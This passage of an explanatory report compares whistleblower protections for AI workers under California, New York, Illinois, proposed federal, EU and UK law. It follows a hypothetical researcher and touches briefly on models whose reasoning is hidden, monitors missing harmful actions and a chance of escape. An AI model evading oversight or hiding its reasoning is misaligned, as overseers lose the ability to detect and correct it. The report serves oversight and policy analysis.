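The argument is untested, and it would suit some cases better than others. Bonta sued over an attack that had already happened, whereas the example researcher is worried about a model that is still in training and may never harm anyone.

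### New York and Illinois

New York law, as written, gives employees broader protection. Debevoise names section 740 of the New York Labor Law as one basis for a claim by someone who loses her job after raising concerns about AI safeguards. Since 2022, this section has protected employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

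Section 740 doesn't require that the danger threaten more than 50 people or that the employee work in risk management. The employee can report to a supervisor or a public body, including members of Congress. She normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. An engineer in a company's New York office may therefore have rights that a colleague with the same job in San Francisco lacks.

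New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but with more detailed safety frameworks and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These duties will also matter to whistleblowers, because section 740 covers reports that a company has broken the law.

Illinois also protects some reports of dangers that break no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's whistleblower statute covers any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. The institute prefers this standard to SB 53's long definition of catastrophic risk. But most people who work on frontier models are in California, so few of them can use the Illinois law.

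### No public case under SB 53 yet

No complaint or retaliation suit under SB 53's whistleblower section appears to have become public by early December 2026, about 11 months after the law took effect. That is a short time for a dispute to reach court. The lack of public cases does not show whether employees have nothing to report, do not trust the law or have made reports that remain confidential.

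From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed. This could give the first indication of how many people have used the law. It won't show how many people decided against reporting, or how many told only their employer.

### The example researcher's five choices

Suppose the example researcher works in California for a large frontier developer. She has evidence that the new design is dangerous but still knows of no violation. Her legal protection then depends largely on whether the company has made her responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents.

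If it has, she can tell her manager with some confidence, because SB 53 protects the report as long as she has reasonable grounds to think the design creates a specific danger of catastrophe. If she works on something else, neither California statute protects her. If she is fired, she might argue that the dismissal went against public policy, a claim courts have developed without a statute, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether this will work.

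Her position is much the same if she reports to the state Attorney General, except that she would be taking confidential information outside the company. SB 53 stops the company from using an NDA to block a covered employee's protected report. But the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets still requires a suspected violation of law. A company that sued her over a protected report might be guilty of retaliation, but no court has decided how the two laws interact. She should see a lawyer before describing the design in detail.

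An invitation to report does not guarantee legal protection. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office encouraged "anyone with information" about cybersecurity incidents or risks involving OpenAI to come forward, but SB 53 and section 1102.5 protect a smaller group of people.

Protection is less certain for an employee who reports to a member of Congress. SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to "a federal authority" but doesn't define the term, which could mean any part of the federal government or only agencies that can enforce the law. Section 1102.5 covers testimony to a public body that is holding a hearing or an investigation, so a committee inquiry would be safer than a private conversation with one member. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly covers reports to members of Congress, but the employee would need to work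 for a listed company and report fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

None of these laws protects her if she tells a safety researcher at another organisation, even if that researcher understands the danger better than any official. Sharing the design could break her NDA and expose her to a trade-secret claim.

The same is true of a journalist, even if the researcher can prove that the company has broken the law. Anonymity might protect her in practice, but if the company identified her, it could dismiss her without breaking any of these statutes.

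The table shows how her position would change if she also had reasonable cause to suspect a breach of law.

| Recipient | Danger only, and her job is to manage serious risks | Danger only, and she has another job | Suspected breach of law, in any job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected by SB 53 if the danger is specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic | Unprotected by statute; a public-policy claim is uncertain | Protected by section 1102.5 |
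| State attorney general | Protected by SB 53 on the same conditions; immunity for trade secrets is uncertain | Unprotected by statute; a public-policy claim is uncertain | Protected by section 1102.5; federal law also allows trade secrets in a confidential report |
| Member of Congress | Uncertain, because SB 53 does not define "federal authority" | Probably unprotected | Uncertain; stronger in a formal inquiry, or for fraud at a listed company |
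| Safety researcher elsewhere | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Journalist | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |

Before she reports anything, the researcher should therefore read her company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. If the company promised in the framework to keep its models' reasoning readable, and the new design breaks that promise, she has a suspected violation to report, and her protection no longer depends on what her job is.

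## What would the proposed federal laws change?

The leading federal proposal, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or AWPA, would protect AI workers in any job and any state who report serious dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Two House proposals on AI safety could override some of the state laws that whistleblowers rely on now. None of the four proposals had become law by early December 2026.

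### What a worker could report under the AWPA

The AWPA would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for work, so it would apply to a bank or hospital that uses AI as well as to a frontier developer. Its definition of AI includes most machine learning but excludes common products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

Workers could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning any lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art system. The bill sets no minimum for how likely or harmful the theft must be. If an engineer found that hundreds of colleagues could copy a frontier model's weights, that lapse would probably meet the definition easily.

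Workers could also report an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. A worker would need only a reasonable belief that the reported conduct fits one of these definitions.

The standard of "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The AWPA, unlike SB 53, sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage and doesn't limit how the harm comes about, so it could cover a model that helped terrorists use conventional explosives.

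#### The employer's response

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the phrase about the employer's response is new to federal whistleblower law. They support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase, because a company could point to almost any action, however cosmetic, and argue that it had responded appropriately. They also expect courts to take years to settle what the phrase means.

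The bill protects a whistleblower who discloses information about conduct that she "reasonably believes" is a violation. She would need good grounds for believing that there was a danger and that the response to it was inadequate, but she would not have to prove either. The claim that she would have to establish both overstates this part of the problem.

The phrase could cause more trouble for a first warning. If the example researcher is the first person to notice a danger, her manager has had no chance to respond to it, so there may be no failure to report yet. A court that read the bill literally could leave her warning unprotected. Her position would be stronger if the people who chose the design already knew how much reasoning it would hide and had gone ahead anyway.

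The definition of an AI violation also leaves out breaches of state law. An employee who reported only that her company had broken its published safety framework, which SB 53 prohibits, would have to rely on California law or show that the breach created a danger. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws because states have passed more AI laws than Congress has.

### Whom she could tell

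A worker could report to her supervisor, or to a colleague she reasonably believes has the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Outside the company, she could go to the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. This would remove the doubt about whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53. The bill does not specify that an agency must be federal, so a state attorney general may qualify, but Gitau and colleagues would prefer that Congress list state officials explicitly.

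The AWPA does not protect someone who tells a journalist, an outside researcher or the public. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosures, except those of classified information, if official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time, if the worker reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation. The futility condition is the easiest to abuse, since an employee who already distrusts her company could readily convince herself that it would ignore her.

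The AWPA protects a report, even one to a permitted recipient, only if it is a "lawful act". This could matter for trade secrets, because the bill contains no immunity for disclosing them and the existing federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law. The bill calls a poor response to a danger an "AI violation" but doesn't make the response illegal; it only forbids retaliation against the person who reports it. A company could therefore argue that an employee who described a secret design to an official had broken trade-secret law and lost her protection. A judge might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to extend the immunity.

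The AWPA would protect the example researcher, whatever her job, if she took her concern to her manager, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress. She would have to reasonably believe that the design posed a substantial and specific danger and that the company had failed to deal with it. She would still have no protection if she told a journalist or a safety researcher outside the company. She also couldn't be sure how much of the design she could safely describe to an official.

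### What would happen after retaliation

The bill would forbid retaliation by dismissal, demotion, threats, harassment or blacklisting, including against former workers. A worker who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, under a procedure borrowed from federal aviation law. She would have to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment, and the burden of proof would then shift to the company.

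If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in a federal court and ask for a jury, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. She would have six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when she learned the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever of the first two periods ends later. But the deadline for the initial complaint comes from the aviation rules, so she may not have six years to file it.

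A worker who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill offers no rewards for information, as Legal 500 notes, and imposes no separate fine on the company. Gitau and colleagues doubt that a payment of $600,000 would deter a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock for its staff. They propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation.

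Workers could not waive these rights by contract, and employers could not force them to arbitrate before seeking relief. This goes further than SB 53, which doesn't mention arbitration.

### Gaps that supporters want to close

Most of the detailed criticism comes from people who want the bill to pass. Gitau and colleagues wrote for AIWI and a think tank, the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. Three of them also wrote the Sayidali article, so the two works are not independent assessments.

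#### Agreements that silence people in advance

The AWPA would make waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable, but would not forbid companies from writing them. A developer could keep an NDA that appeared to ban every outside report, and would face no penalty unless it retaliated against someone who reported. Gitau and colleagues want a ban on obstructing reports, like the one in the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

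The AWPA's text supports this criticism. The bill forbids retaliation "because of" a disclosure, but in 2024 OpenAI threatened people's shares because they would not sign its exit papers. Those who had not yet reported anything might have had no claim under the bill.

#### Shares

The bill provides for double back pay but does not specify whether that includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who earned that much, half of it in shares, and lost a year's work would receive about $557,000 in back pay if a court doubled only her salary, or about $1.1 million if it also counted her shares.

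Gitau and colleagues concede that the bill probably lets a worker recover vested shares, and the bill also allows damages and "any other appropriate remedy". This narrows the gap. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about unvested shares, because courts often treat their loss as speculative. Senior staff, who tend to hold the most equity and know the most about a dangerous project, would have the most to lose from an unfavourable ruling.

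#### Outside testers

Under the AWPA, an employer is someone who pays the worker. If a researcher's testing organisation examines a model without payment from its developer, she therefore has no claim against the developer for cutting off her access. She would have some protection against her own organisation, because the bill also covers reports of dangers that the worker's employer did not cause. For example, if the developer complained and the testing organisation dismissed her for going to Congress, she could bring a claim against the organisation under the AWPA.

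Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They have good reason to worry about narrow definitions. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many of them because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

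#### Visas

Many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them. The AWPA's general ban on discrimination might cover a company that withdrew its sponsorship in retaliation, but the researcher could be forced to leave the country long before she won her case. Gitau and colleagues propose giving such researchers work authorisation and protection from removal while their complaints are pending.

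### Employers' worries

Employers could object that the bill holds them to a vague standard. Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" for decades, but mostly in cases about government employees, and they would have to work out how it applies to a model whose reasoning is hard to read. Experts disagreed about Astra's design, and people on both sides could have held reasonable beliefs. But the AWPA would only stop a company from punishing the person who reported such a model, not from building it, so a borderline case would burden an employer much less than it would under a law that banned dangerous designs. The words "appropriately respond" are harder to defend, because neither employers nor employees can be sure what response they require.

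Companies also worry that whistleblowers will reveal their secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's methods by hiring the rival's staff. Such a law could also protect people who published information that helped others copy a dangerous capability. The AWPA largely avoids both problems because it does not protect disclosures to competitors or the public.

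The AWPA would let a worker report to any of more than 500 members of Congress, but it sets no rules for how their offices should store the report, so the government could still leak it. The institute recommends a formal reporting process, ideally run by an agency with experience of handling sensitive AI information. The bill creates no such office, and the Department of Labor would handle only complaints of retaliation.

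An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could also report a danger to make her dismissal look like retaliation. The reasonable-belief requirement would exclude invented dangers, but not a real concern reported with mixed motives. Her employer would then need good evidence that it had other reasons to dismiss her, and a written record of poor reviews from before the report would help.

One of Gitau and colleagues' proposals would make this tactic more attractive. They want courts to presume retaliation if a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, as a California law already requires. The company could rebut the presumption, but an employee who expected to be dismissed would still have a strong reason to file a report first. The presumption would also help honest whistleblowers whose managers never wrote down the real reason for acting against them. Whether the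 presumption is worth having depends on how often each situation arises, and nobody has good figures for either.

### The other proposals

Sayidali and colleagues describe the defence-bill amendment as nearly identical to the AWPA. The AWPA already covers contractors, although they credit the amendment with adding them. The amendment's main advantage is that Congress passes a defence bill every year, while a separate whistleblower bill can stall indefinitely.

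On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft with its own section against retaliation. Obernolte is also the lead sponsor of the AWPA in the House, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers. Sayidali and colleagues say all three proposals use a reasonable-belief standard, protect internal and external reports, and bar forced arbitration, but they consider the AWPA the strongest.

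The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills for different committees. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that this bill would make developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Saxena does not mention whistleblowers, so the draft's protections for them may not have moved into the new bill.

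#### What pre-emption could do to state law

The House draft would pre-empt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The pre-emption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still apply their general laws and regulate what happens after a company deploys a model. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

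SB 53's whistleblower section would be at risk because it applies only to frontier developers, which makes it hard to describe as a general law. California could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not model development. If a court disagreed, a risk researcher in San Francisco would lose her main statutory protection for reporting a danger that involves no violation of law.

New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 would probably survive because they cover ordinary employers too. If SB 53's safety duties disappeared, Californians would have fewer state violations to report under section 1102.5, but they might be able to report violations of the FRONTIER Act's new federal duties instead.

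Pre-emption would do the most damage if Congress passed it without protection for whistleblowers. The AWPA has no clause overriding state law. Passing both pre-emption and the AWPA would leave many workers better protected than they are today, although risk staff in California could lose SB 53's monthly updates on internal reports.

Opponents of the draft's pre-emption clause include Public Citizen, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and Public Knowledge, which had signed a letter supporting the AWPA a year earlier. Two technology trade groups backed the draft. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

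Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. They add that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. That test could be hard to apply to whistleblower rules. If Congress added the AWPA's protections to the bill, the federal law would cover more people than SB 53 but would lack California's anonymous internal channel, and a judge might have to decide which was stricter.

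### Where the proposals stand

According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, 22 organisations wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in June 2025 to support the AWPA, which his committee is responsible for. The bill was still pending in late September 2026, when Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a recorded vote.

The attempt failed, but Legal 500 does not explain why. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*, a report on another bill, explains that any single lawmaker can block a bill under this procedure. The failure therefore reveals little about how the full Senate would vote. Congress then left to campaign, and both chambers were expected to stay away for all of October, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026).

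The defence bill may be the last chance this year to pass whistleblower protections. Lawmakers were still negotiating its final text at the start of December, and Lau and colleagues describe a push to add controls on AI chip exports. It is unclear whether the version Congress passes will include the whistleblower amendment.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The AWPA and the FRONTIER Act will lapse if they have not passed by then, and so will the amendment unless the final defence bill includes it. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and committees would start over. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

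Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. This may not hurt the AWPA's chances much, since half of its original Senate sponsors were Democrats, but Grassley will be in the minority. If he and Coons reintroduce the bill, they could remove the words about an appropriate response before it reaches a committee.

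## What do European and British law protect?

European law already has several protections that the AWPA's supporters want Congress to add. It protects some people who go public, penalises companies that obstruct reports and covers many outsiders who work with a company. But it applies only to people who suspect a breach of certain EU laws. British law also protects people who report a danger when no law has been broken, although it covers fewer people.

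### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) set minimum standards for protecting whistleblowers, which member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. All of them had done so by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive for AI workers. They add that the European Commission found in 2024 that several countries' laws were too narrow or offered too little protection against retaliation. Employees therefore need to check their own country's law.

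The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers and suppliers' staff. Former workers and job applicants qualify too. It also protects people who help with a report, and colleagues or relatives whom a company might punish for it.

This wide definition could protect outside testers. A person can report a breach at another organisation that she deals with through her work, and the Directive forbids cancelling a contract for services early as a reprisal. A developer that ended a testing contract because the tester had gone to a regulator would probably break this rule. A researcher whose only link to the developer was its public terms of service would have a weaker claim.

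The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach that the Directive covers. She can report a breach that is "very likely to occur", or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording.

#### Reporting and going public

A whistleblower can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, then explain within three months what they have done or plan to do about it. Authorities have similar deadlines but can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A whistleblower who reports anonymously is still protected if the company later identifies her.

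The Directive protects someone who goes public if at least one of these conditions applies:

- she has reported to an authority, whether or not she reported internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively.

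An unanswered internal report alone is not enough. Many fears about AI escaping human control involve irreversible damage, but the employee would still have to connect the danger to a breach of EU law.

#### Burden of proof and trade secrets

In court, the employee has to prove that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as dismissal. The court must then presume retaliation unless the company proves that it had "duly justified grounds". Under SB 53, by contrast, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the punishment.

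The European Union's rules also let her reveal a trade secret if she reasonably believes this is necessary to expose the breach. Unlike the American immunity, this protection can cover a public disclosure as well as a confidential report. But if she could demonstrate the breach with test results alone, she might be liable for also handing over the model's design. Authorities that receive a trade secret may use it only as needed to follow up the report.

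A whistleblower is not liable for obtaining the information unless doing so was a crime in itself, such as hacking. Her employer cannot remove any of these rights through an NDA or an arbitration clause. Countries must also penalise companies that hinder reports and people who knowingly report false information.

### How the AI Act fits in

The Directive covers breaches in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. The later AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. This extension is in Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*.

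Article 87 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, but did not change Article 87 or its starting date. Until those rules apply, employees have fewer breaches to report. The delay does not affect the separate duties for general-purpose models.

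National law may still have gaps. A directive is addressed to governments, so an employee who sues a private company normally relies on her country's legislation. If her country has not added the AI Act to its whistleblower law, a court may have to decide whether Article 87 protects her anyway.

#### What staff could report about a frontier model

According to Kodama and Chen, the Act's safety duties apply to companies that have used at least 10²⁵ calculations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The duties include protecting the model against theft, and Koivula and Koch give inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a breach that an employee could report.

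A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, but Meta has not. Signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model, along with risks from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, within five days if someone steals a model's weights. Evaluators should be able to read a model's chain of thought where appropriate, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days before release.

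These commitments are specific enough for employees to check. A company that gave testers only three days and no access to the chain of thought would depart from the Code. This would not automatically breach the Act, since companies can show compliance in other ways, but an employee would have better grounds for suspecting a breach.

The Act does not ban a design merely for making a model's reasoning hard to read. If a company has assessed the risk properly, taken suitable precautions and decided to continue, an employee who disagrees may have no breach to report. Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The Act applies to companies outside Europe if they place a model on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

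The Code goes further than the Directive in one respect, because its protection doesn't depend on a breach of law. Kodama and Chen quote its signatories' pledge not to retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risks and has reasonable grounds to believe it. However, the Code is voluntary, and an employee might not be able to enforce the pledge in court.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

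The AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the case and answer the Office's questions without revealing their identity. Members of the public can use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but they must identify themselves.

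The EU AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to tell the reporter within 14 whether it can handle the case (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (AIWI, 2025) adds that three designated staff members receive the reports, and that the Office needs the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not an entirely independent source, and it acknowledges that it can't verify how well the protections work in practice.

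The Directive treats reports to EU bodies like reports to national authorities, so a qualifying report through this tool has the same protection. But the Office also invites reports of other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. Someone who reports such an activity without suspecting a breach may have anonymity, but she may have no legal protection if her employer identifies her.

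Employees in the United States can use the tool too, although AIWI notes that they would not gain EU protection against retaliation. Disclosing trade secrets is also risky for them, because the American immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials and probably doesn't extend to officials in Brussels.

The Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or what it did with them. The Directive requires governments to send the Commission any annual figures they have from national authorities, but this does not cover the Office's own tool.

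### The example researcher in the EU

Suppose the example researcher works in an EU country that has adopted only the Directive's minimum standards. She believes the new design is dangerous but suspects no breach, so the Directive does not protect her. She should find out whether her company has assessed how the design affects its ability to control the model. If the company has skipped that assessment and plans to release the model in Europe, she may have reasonable grounds to report a likely breach of the AI Act.

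An employee would be safest using the company's official channel or going to an authority. The EU Whistleblower Directive refers to reports made through designated internal channels, so a conversation with a manager might not count. A private conversation with a safety researcher outside the company probably wouldn't count either, because it is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public.

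She could be better protected in Ireland or France, because countries may go beyond the EU minimum. Irish law also protects reports that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, and French law covers reports of threats to the public interest. In either country, she might be protected without identifying a breach of the AI Act.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The UK left the EU before the Directive's deadline and did not adopt it. British whistleblowers rely mainly on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added protections to general employment law. One ground for protection is that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger doesn't have to be catastrophic or illegal. The worker must reasonably believe that her information tends to show the danger and that reporting it is in the public interest.

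The conditions depend on whom she tells:

- **Her employer, or a lawyer she asks for advice:** there are no further conditions.
- **An official on the government's list of "prescribed persons", which includes regulators and members of the House of Commons:** she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and concerns a subject assigned to that recipient.
- **Anyone else, including a journalist:** she must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must show that the disclosure was reasonable in the circumstances. She must normally have told her employer or a prescribed person first, or have good reason to fear retaliation or, if there is no suitable prescribed person, the loss of evidence. This last requirement does not apply if the matter is exceptionally serious.

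The Act covers employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally. It generally leaves out people who run their own businesses, volunteers and job applicants. An outside tester would have protection against her own employer, but usually not against a developer that cut off her access.

Any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure is void. But the Act lacks the Directive's express immunity for disclosing trade secrets, so a worker sued for revealing a design might also have to argue that the disclosure served the public interest.

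A worker who proves that her employer dismissed her for whistleblowing can receive compensation without an upper limit. However, the report must have been the main reason for the dismissal. The Act also does not generally require employers to run a reporting channel or investigate the reports they receive.

#### The example researcher in London

In London, the example researcher could be protected for telling her manager about the design even if she suspected no breach of law. She would need to give facts, such as how often monitors missed harmful actions in tests, because tribunals have held that a general expression of concern may not count as information.

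The word "likely" could cause more difficulty. In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 case about a suspected breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal interpreted it as "more probable than not". If a tribunal applied that reading to a warning about an AI model, the whistleblower would need reasonable grounds to believe that the model would probably endanger someone. She would not have to show that the person would probably be hurt. Someone who thought the model had a 5% chance of escaping might fail this test, even if she expected an escape to be disastrous.

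She might also struggle to find the right regulator, since Britain has none dedicated to frontier AI. The Health and Safety Executive deals with some dangers that work creates for the public, but it is unclear whether its responsibilities extend to a model in training. The government's AI Security Institute has more relevant expertise, but it is a research body, not a regulator.

British law might even protect her if she told a safety researcher at another organisation. A tribunal would consider who received the information, and she could argue that a discreet expert was a more reasonable choice than a newspaper. She would still have to meet the other conditions for telling an outsider.

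The table compares her position in London with that of an employee in an EU country that follows the Directive's minimum standards.

| Recipient | EU, danger only | EU, suspected breach of the AI Act | London, danger only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her company | Unprotected | Protected through the official channel; less certain if she tells only her manager | Protected if she reasonably believes someone is likely to be endangered |
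| Regulator | Unprotected, although signatories to the Code have pledged not to retaliate | Protected, including through the AI Office's tool | Protected if it is prescribed for the subject and she reasonably believes the information is substantially true |
| Member of parliament | Unprotected | Probably unprotected | Possibly protected, on the conditions for prescribed persons |
| Safety researcher elsewhere | Unprotected | Probably unprotected | Possibly protected, on the stricter conditions for outsiders |
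| Journalist | Unprotected | Protected if she meets the conditions for going public | Possibly protected, on the stricter conditions for outsiders |

### Proposals for reform

Campaigners have long wanted Britain to replace the 1998 Act. Baroness Kramer's Protection for Whistleblowing Bill, introduced in the House of Lords in 2022, would have created an independent Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and oversee how organisations handled reports. Parliament did not pass it. The charity Protect has called for a duty on employers to investigate concerns and for wider coverage. Both changes would help in AI, because the Act does not cover outside testers and allows companies to ignore warnings.

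The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the grounds for a protected disclosure but did not add a ground specific to AI.

The Directive required the European Commission to report by December 2025 on how national laws were working and to consider extending the Directive to more EU legislation. Ganz and Koch would go further and protect reports of any danger to public health and safety, as New York does. EU governments can already do this in their own laws.

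### An American contract in Europe

Sources differ on how the Directive applies to someone who works in Berlin for a Californian company under a contract that specifies California law. Kodama and Chen describe the Directive's protection as applying to employees whose contracts are governed by EU law. Koivula and Koch state a similar rule but conclude that someone based in the EU under a non-EU contract is still covered.

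For most employees, the second view is probably right. Under the EU's Rome I regulation, an employment contract can specify foreign law, but it can't take away the mandatory protections of the country where the employee normally works. The Directive also prevents employers from using a contract to waive its protections. The employee in Berlin should therefore keep her German rights, although they would protect her only if she reported a breach that German law covers.

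Workers with other arrangements have less secure protection. An engineer who normally works in San Francisco and spends two months in Dublin would probably remain under California law. A self-employed contractor can't rely on Rome I's special rule for employees, so the contract's choice of California law might matter more.

An employee's rights in London do not depend on which country's law governs her contract. Someone who normally works there for an American company can usually bring a claim in a British employment tribunal.

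A whistleblower who wins in a European court may still not recover everything she has lost. Her salary may come from a local subsidiary while her shares come from the American parent company, under a separate agreement. If the parent cancelled those shares, she might have to pursue a claim against it in the United States. Before reporting, she should ask a lawyer which company employs her, which one controls her shares and where she could enforce a judgment against each.

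## Can a danger be reported without spreading the design?

A researcher can usually report what a dangerous system does without explaining how to build it. But an expert may not believe her without the details she leaves out. Computer security researchers have faced this problem for years, and she could borrow some of their methods.

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines information hazards as involving only true information. A design that doesn't work is not a hazard in this sense, because publishing it teaches nobody to build anything dangerous, but the person deciding whether to publish a design often can't tell whether it works.

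Suppose the example researcher writes to an official saying only that her company is training a dangerous model. She gives no secrets away, but the official has no reason to take her letter more seriously than any other. She could add that monitors caught 90% of the previous model's harmful actions in tests and catch only 60% of this one's. The official could then ask the company about those figures, and a competitor couldn't copy the model from them. A diagram of the model's layers would help an expert judge the cause, but it would also help the competitor. Even one word can be a strong hint. After The Information reported that Astra used recurrence, anyone could look up the published research on it.

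### The case for silence

Some people who work on AI safety argue that researchers should publish almost no ideas about AI, including ideas meant to make it safer. Far more people and money go into making AI capable than into making it safe, and hardly any finding helps only the safety side. A method for understanding a model's internal workings may also show its developer how to improve the model. On this view, researchers should withhold any idea, however small its effect, unless publishing it would help safety more than capability.

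Supporters of the same view give little weight to whether an idea is already public, because many people who could use it haven't noticed it. Adding a warning may make things worse by showing readers which ideas are powerful. Supporters would like trusted researchers to share ideas privately, but they concede that no system exists for this. Some researchers would therefore have to tell nobody.

The *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, is a less extreme version. It sorted the company's projects into three levels. Staff could discuss public projects with anyone, private ones with certain groups, and secret ones only with people on a written list. A new technical project that might conceivably make AI more capable started as secret. The chief executive had access to everything and settled disputes. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including executives, would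 be dismissed.

Keeping such lists short reduces the risk of a leak. If each of 30 people independently has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is about 21%.

Conjecture defined hazards broadly, including both new ways to train networks faster and the news that Conjecture was using a published method, since that news might draw attention to the method. Under a similar rule, a warning that a developer had adopted a known but dangerous design could be a violation even if it gave no technical detail.

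The policy also told staff to share secrets by word of mouth and to avoid writing them down where possible. This makes secrets harder to steal, but it would leave a whistleblower with few documents to back up her account. Conjecture promised not to dismiss anyone for raising a concern in good faith unless they had shared something particularly egregious. The published policy has no explicit exception for reports to a regulator.

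### What secrecy costs

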